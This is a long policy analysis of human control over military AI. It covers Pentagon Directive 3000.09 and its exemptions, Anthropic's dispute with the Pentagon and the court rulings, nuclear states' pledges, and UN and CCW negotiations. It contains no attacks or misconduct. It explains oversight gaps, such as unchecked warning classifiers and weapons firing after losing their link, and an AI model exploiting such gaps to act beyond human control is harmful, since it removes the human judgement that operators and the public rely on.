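The Air Force's promise that a human operator will decide when a CCA fires goes further than general Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, does not ban weapons with no human in the loop, although many people believe that the United States does. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under the directive, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

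The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a version that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed in November 2012. The new version has 24 pages, up from 15, mostly because it adds ethical principles for AI, a flow chart and a working group that advises on which weapons need senior review. It also changes "human operator" to "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but this makes no practical difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

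### What the directive requires

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot.

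Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Before development, officials check that the design allows for this judgement in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander could therefore exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to send a weapon, hours before it finds a target. The flexible wording allows for ship defences that must fire within seconds, but it also gives officials wide discretion to decide that a weapon complies.

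Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

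The testing requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator. Testers must also check that software changes made after fielding have not weakened critical safety features. The directive calls for an acceptable risk of unintended attacks rather than the lowest possible risk, which would require a weapon that never fired.

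Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the separate duties to test a weapon and check that it is legal.

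Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. The process may have deterred bad proposals, or the Pentagon may have classified most of its weapons as exempt.

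The directive also covers only weapons. It would not cover the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, even though the chatbot's answer nearly led to an armed boarding.

### Applying the rules to an uncrewed fighter

The same jet could fall into different categories depending on how the Air Force intended to use it.

| What the jet does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks an aircraft or a particular formation that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
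| Fires at threats to itself while an operator can stop it | Supervised autonomous, exempt | Not required |
| Hunts any aircraft of a certain type while an operator can stop it | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Hunts the same aircraft without radio contact | Autonomous | Required twice |

A supervised weapon on a crewed ship is exempt from senior review only for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles has neither limit, though their targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Materiel clearly includes an incoming missile and, on a plain reading, a piloted aircraft. The Air Force could therefore field, without a senior review, an uncrewed jet that shoots down piloted aircraft in self-defence, as long as an operator could intervene. A jet designed to keep firing after it lost its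 radio link would not fit the exemption.

A jet that hunts autonomously needs both reviews, but the officials could approve it. An order to attack any J-20 in an area would count as autonomous hunting, because the directive says that a particular model of aircraft is not a "specific target group". A commander also needs approval to change a semi-autonomous CCA's settings so that it hunts autonomously. In a war, if jamming kept forcing the jets to return to base, a waiver would be the quickest lawful way around this rule.

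On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have been early September. No replacement appears to be public. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon is also preparing a new command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October.

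### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The directive leaves so much to officials' judgement that a supplier's contract can be stricter than Pentagon policy. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had such a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests.

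American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

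In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

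The Pentagon objected to a company having what Hegseth called "veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

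#### The question about a missile attack

Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to its limits. The Washington Post reported that Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

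No public record settles who is right. Even in the official's version, Claude would have kept working without a call, because Anthropic had no way to stop it. But officers with minutes to act should not have to wonder whether they are breaking a contract, so the Pentagon had good reason to want clear terms.

The exchange was about shooting down a missile, not launching one. During the dispute, the Pentagon said it would keep a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and had no plan to give that decision to AI.

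### The break and OpenAI's terms

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

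Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. He signed a formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Even so, Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

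OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract permits all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to approve each target, so the clause forbids less than it seems to. OpenAI put more weight on practical safeguards, saying it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

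Anthropic had stricter contract terms but no technical means of enforcing them, while OpenAI accepted broader terms and kept more control over how its models ran. A model in a distant data centre could not guide a jet that had lost its radio link, but it could help choose targets before the link failed. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a message to staff, according to a press report in the court record.

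### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

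The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that this did not require a bad motive, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not access an installed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

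Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception, and argued that the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a "national security threat".

The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different laws, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin pointed to official complaints about Anthropic's statements in the press. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Amodei had rejected the term and criticised the demand in the same public statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Neither court decided whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons.

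On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation remains in force in the meantime. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was by then well advanced in replacing Claude for classified work.

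### Who should set the limits

The government's case is partly about democracy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, what the military could do would depend on which product it had bought. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The concern grows as a model becomes harder to replace, because a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" could leave officers unsure, for instance, whether Claude may rank targets for a weapon that then fires by itself.

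A supplier may know better than its customer how its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can state a maximum safe speed without claiming authority over the air force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions, and a developer that has seen its model fail has reason to say that this evidence is missing. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left the military free to pursue the uses Anthropic refused.

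This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. A limit based on reliability should end once tests show that the model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon could run those tests. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was largely about what a government should do, which is a political question even if the company's worries were sound. Anthropic mixed the two kinds of objection by also saying that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

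The two principles are easier to reconcile than they seem in this dispute, because a government can refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, and a supplier can refuse to sell. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its supplier. It is harder to settle whether the government may also punish a supplier for refusing. If it may, a company that doubts its model's safety has a strong reason not to say so, and the Pentagon could lose a warning it needs.

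### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing the limits into law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and its use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for launching nuclear weapons. The first two restrictions closely match the ones Anthropic refused to drop.

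The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July. To become law, the rules would also need approval from both chambers and, normally, the president. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes concern among congressional Democrats that the administration wants to use the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 to weaken safety procedures and human involvement.

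A law would be harder to remove than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive alone. It would also apply to every supplier's product at once. If Congress prohibited a use, a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer allow it, whatever the company's own policy. But a law would also be more rigid. If it required a person to approve every target, it could disable defences against missiles that arrive in seconds, so it would need exemptions like those in the directive. Congress would have to decide how far the exemption for uncrewed fighters should extend.

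## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

Pentagon rules allow for weapons that attack without a person's approval, but the United States does not claim the right to use nuclear weapons this way. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. They are the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), along with India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. Israel and North Korea have made no known pledge.

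In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The governments that followed this advice worded their pledges differently, and some cover many more of the steps from detection to launch than others.

### What each government wrote

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest clear promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. They promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and over actions that inform or carry out those decisions. They offered this as one of nine points the conference could endorse, but the conference ended without adopting a final document.

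In another of the nine points, the three governments say they have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This promise matters as much as the one about human control, because leaders who have no time to think have very little control. It is hard to reconcile with the American option of launch on warning.

The Arms Control Association has collected the other wordings in the table. The Russian one is an unofficial machine translation.

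| Who and when | Key words | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons; no steps named |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The information, the decision and its execution |
| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same |
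| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | The execution |
| China, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| Pakistan, reply to a 2024 UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
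| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including those on alert levels |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field; no steps named |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT conference | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" | The information, the decision and its execution |
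| France, report to the 2026 NPT conference | Refers to the 2022 promise | As in 2022 |

The American wording changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The Biden administration promised a human in the loop for all "critical" actions, so officials could exempt a step by calling it minor. The Trump administration dropped the word "critical", but it also dropped the requirement for a person at each such action. One officer somewhere in the process of informing the president might now be enough to meet the pledge. Both versions also cover decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which no other pledge in the table mentions.

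Section 1638 is narrower. Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people carry out the president's nuclear orders. That principle does not cover the information on which a president bases those orders. The section states a policy and sets no penalty.

China's two statements address different problems. Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The white paper a year later calls for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". That aim does not cover a launch that a leader properly orders because of a false warning, since the launch is authorised. On an ordinary reading, the call for human control also does not cover warning radars, because they are not weapons systems.

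Russia's promise has the widest scope and the least detail. It gives people a "decisive role", which still allows machines many other roles. Russia also promises strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders, but Perimeter is meant for use when those leaders are dead. In a separate comment to the UN, Russia opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. Pakistan uses that phrase in its statement, so the two governments could not easily agree on wording even though both support human control.

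In its statement, Pakistan supports a principle but makes no promise about its own forces. But it also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI, which repeats the "informing and executing" wording.

### How the wording applies to a warning filter

The US military may already be close to using AI in a way that tests the wording of these commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". The commander did not say whether these included missile warning data.

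If a learned classifier read the infrared data from early-warning satellites, it would pass probable launches to a warning crew. It would discard whatever it classified as sunlight or a forest fire, and nobody would review the discarded data.

This arrangement is consistent with the statement by Biden and Xi, because a human, the president, would still control "the decision to use nuclear weapons", even if every fact on the president's screen had come through the classifier. The same would be true if the military removed the warning crew and sent the alerts straight to the president.

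The 2022 wording covers the classifier, because a missile alert is critical to informing the president's decision. Sending alerts straight to the president would break that promise, but it is less clear what would satisfy it. On a loose reading, it might be enough for engineers to set the classifier's thresholds in advance. A stricter reading would require a crew to confirm each alert, and an even stricter one would also require that the crew have the raw data and enough time to inspect it. The three governments cannot have meant that a person must look at every sensor reading, because fixed-rule software has filtered out noise for decades and they describe their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy".

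Having a crew confirm each alert would also catch only false alarms. If the classifier dismissed a real launch, the crew would see no alert to check.

The table shows how three of the wordings apply to tasks that software might perform with nobody checking its work, assuming that each task counts as critical.

| Task | "The decision to use" (Biden and Xi) | "Execution" (section 1638) | "Informing and executing" (2022 paper) |
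|---|---|---|---|
| Separating launches from noise | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks the promise |
| Choosing which strike options the president sees | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks the promise |
| Relaying the president's order and firing the missiles | Allowed | Conflicts with the policy | Breaks the promise |
| Deciding to launch | Breaks the promise | Conflicts with the policy | Breaks the promise |

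The decision-only wording also does not specify when the human has to decide. A government using the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed could claim that the president had decided years earlier, by choosing the responses in advance. The 2022 wording closes most of this gap by requiring human involvement in the execution as well.

### North Korea's law and Israel's silence

North Korea's law on nuclear policy runs counter to a pledge of human control. The law, which parliament adopted in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers the command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

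The law does not mention AI. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would launch the weapons, or that officers have standing orders to launch if they lose contact with Kim. No public evidence shows whether North Korea has prepared either. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, so an obvious purpose of the law is to warn that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The law would serve that purpose even without an automatic system.

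North Korea's law, as written, sets a looser condition for a strike than the one reported for Perimeter, which required evidence of nuclear explosions. A conventional attack or a cyberattack could endanger North Korea's command system. If officers or software followed the law literally, a mistaken belief that such an attack had begun might be enough to trigger a nuclear strike.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. A promise about who would decide to use them would amount to confirming that they exist, so Israel's silence about human control is not evidence that it has automated anything. Outsiders also have no Israeli statement on the subject to hold it to.

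### The General Assembly's resolution of 2025

In late 2025, countries without nuclear weapons tried to turn the separate pledges into a common standard. Mexico proposed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. According to an automatic transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico had been consulting other countries about the text since July, and its delegate stressed that the resolution would create no new body and require no money. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command.

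In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly does four things:

1. It "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone.
2. It urges nuclear-armed states that have not yet done so to publish policies to this effect. These policies should affirm that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and states should voluntarily tell other countries how they put the policies into practice.
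3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It places the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". Its introduction warns of hallucinations, automation bias and less time to respond. It also quotes earlier pledges. It cites the Biden and Xi statement for the United States and China, but cites the "informing and executing" wording only for France and Britain. The United States had helped write that wording in 2022 and restated it in May 2026.

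The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

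#### Why states that promise human control voted no

In a joint explanation, France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The objection has some basis, because the resolution mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as checking that states have given up weapons, and leaves out the possibility that better software could prevent a false alarm.

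But the three governments could have supported the demand for human control and criticised the omission, as Australia did. They may also have objected to being asked for more than they had promised. Their 2022 paper covers "critical" actions, while the resolution covers command systems as a whole and asks governments to explain how they carry out their policies. France and Britain did not oppose a broader resolution on military AI, according to a UN press release, so those two were probably objecting to the nuclear subject.

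Russia's delegate called the resolution premature. He argued that countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. Russia also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The missing definitions are a problem, as the warning filter example shows. However, the resolution calls for work on common understandings, which is the obvious way to solve it. The nuclear-armed states have also not held the talks that Russia says should come first.

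According to RSIS, China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan objected that the resolution overlooked dangers outside nuclear command. This objection has merit, because AI that tracks submarines and mobile missiles is outside nuclear command. Pakistan also wanted recognition that states run their command systems differently and disclose different amounts about them.

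Some countries that did not oppose the text also had doubts. In the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, Switzerland says it voted yes but thinks the text takes too little account of what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. It abstained on a paragraph about technical failures, partly because the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Japan abstained on the whole resolution because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted yes but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear-armed states, which still rejected it.

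Zimbabwe (2025) supported human control but insisted that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". Countries that want to abolish these weapons have reason to be careful, because a rule about who may launch them can sound like acceptance of their use.

The Assembly was due to return to the subject in autumn 2026, but as of early December there seems to be no public report of a successor resolution. That month, the countries that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, held a meeting and called for nuclear weapons to stay under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), a Mexican newspaper report, puts their number at 75 and notes that the nuclear powers did not attend.

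### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members normally hold a review conference every five years, and the one in the spring of 2026 was the first since the American, British and French promise of 2022. Unlike the General Assembly, the conference meets under a treaty that obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

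The conference's clearest contribution on AI was to give governments an occasion to restate their positions, which the United States, Russia and France did in their national reports. All three had voted against the General Assembly's resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish such policies, yet within about six months each had made a written statement on human control. This does not show that the resolution persuaded them, because the treaty's members already expected reports from the nuclear powers, France referred only to its old promise, and the American wording closely followed a policy from 2022. Russia's statement is the most interesting of the three because its earlier comment to the UN had concerned weapons with AI in general.

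The five did not agree on what their promises mean. In July 2026, after the conference, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting human control into practice. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), a September editorial in the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, concluded that keeping a human in the loop was necessary but not sufficient.

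### How much the promises are worth

Most of the pledges are unilateral, so a government can change or drop its own without anyone else's consent. The exceptions, the 2022 joint paper and the statement by Biden and Xi, are not treaties. Outsiders also cannot check whether a state is keeping its pledge. Satellite images cannot show whether officers in a command centre examine the raw data or approve whatever the software displays. A pledge in a white paper would therefore do little to reassure the United States if it suspected that China had automated part of its warning system.

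Leaders' own interests give the pledges some credibility. A president or party chief has little reason to give a machine the state's most important power, and an authoritarian leader who fears disloyal generals may be just as reluctant to trust software that those generals' engineers control. For most governments, a promise to keep the launch decision in human hands is probably sincere, and they give up little by making it because they do not want to delegate that decision.

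Leaders have a much stronger reason to automate the work that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons than to automate the decision itself, because automating that work could save them time. A promise to keep humans in control of that work would therefore restrain them more than a promise about the decision alone. Only the United States, Britain and France have clearly made such a promise in their own policies, and they have not explained how a warning crew would keep it.

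Self-interest can also favor automating retaliation if a leader expects to die in the first strike. Fear of such a strike was behind Perimeter and, apparently, North Korea's law. Promises of human control therefore deserve the most doubt when they come from the states with the strongest motive to automate retaliation. North Korea, one of those states, has made no such promise.

Even an unverified promise can matter inside a government. An officer who objects to a design that sends alerts directly to the president can cite published policy, and Congress can ask whether a new system complies with it. The American promise has also remained in place after a change of president. The Trump administration restated it in 2026 while it was voting against UN texts on military AI and rewriting the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. This suggests that the policy has support beyond one party.

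Public pledges may also make it harder to use automated nuclear threats of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz describe. A government that had repeatedly promised human control would have to break its word publicly to make such a threat, and might lose the support of neutral states that had voted for the General Assembly's resolution. In a desperate war, it might do so anyway. The broken promise could even make the threat more frightening by showing how far the government was willing to go.

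## International talks on autonomous weapons

Pledges about nuclear weapons do not cover an uncrewed fighter carrying non-nuclear missiles. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from 1980 with 128 member states. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The newest, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003.

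Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the present talks to 2016, when the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Most of the experts are diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments. In 2023 the members asked the group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding protocol or a voluntary text, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same draft. But the consensus rule lets any member block the result.

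The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" between sessions. By early September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating on the basis of the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership. Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states in favour of a binding treaty in general.

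The United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. Diplomats said the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington had formally lobbied at least six governments (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The group adopted a weaker version of its report on 4 September. Phrases on human control and protection had disappeared, according to the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Human Rights Watch still considered the text sufficient for starting negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

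### The review conference of November 2026

The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states wanted to finish in 2027.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account by a supporter of a treaty, follows the wording through the last night as the majority gave way:

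1. Members would negotiate a "framework protocol" that set out existing law and added rules "where appropriate".
2. They would negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumably a protocol.
3. At about two in the morning, the text became "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

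Members accepted the last version on Saturday 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. This is a small advance, although the Swiss government called it a "significant step forward". The group may now draft a whole instrument instead of elements for one, but Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming law.

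### Votes in the General Assembly

The same proposals pass easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table lists the votes in the Assembly's First Committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
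| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Finish the draft with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Move to negotiations in the CCW |

Support for the resolutions has barely changed, although their requests have become more demanding. The important shift was by the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports the 2026 vote, which took place less than three weeks before the review conference. The resolutions are not binding and left the negotiations to the CCW, where the losing side could block them.

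In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined him that October. They repeated their appeal in August 2026. Since the new mandate runs to the end of 2028, states will miss the deadline by at least two years.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Guterres proposed a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate all others. Many governments accept this two-part structure but disagree about how much the ban should cover.

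*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the 18 December 2025 draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains a narrow ban. The ban covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as those laws require. Existing law already forbids nearly all of this, so the ban would mostly spell out how that law applies to autonomous weapons.

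The regulations call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which commanders would exercise partly by limiting a weapon's targets, area of operation, time and number of attacks. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable itself. It should not significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning during the flight. The draft uses "should" for these measures, which is weaker than "shall" in a legal text.

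The ICRC wants a treaty to go further than existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may no longer be a military target by the time a weapon finds it.

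Neither addition is likely to stop an uncrewed jet from hunting enemy fighters, because a fighter is military by nature and the jet's software would look for an aircraft, not the pilot inside.

### How the draft would treat three uncrewed jets

The December 2025 draft applies to a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The table shows how this definition would apply to three jets.

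| Jet | Is it a lethal autonomous weapon? | What the draft would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot approves each shot | Not if it is unable to fire without approval; arguable if approval is only a setting | Possibly nothing beyond existing law |
| It fires by itself while a person can stop it | Yes | Limits on targets, area, time and attacks, and a way to deactivate it |
| It fires after losing its link | Yes | The same limits, with a mechanism that disables it without a link |

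The jet in the first row is hard to classify because the definition depends on what the jet can do, not on how a pilot uses it today. If a commander could remove the need for approval by changing a setting, the jet might count as autonomous even on flights where a pilot approves every shot. Approval also has to be specific. Under the draft, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person has set the "parameters of the target(s)", so a pilot who authorised attacks on any J-20 in an area would be using an autonomous weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction.

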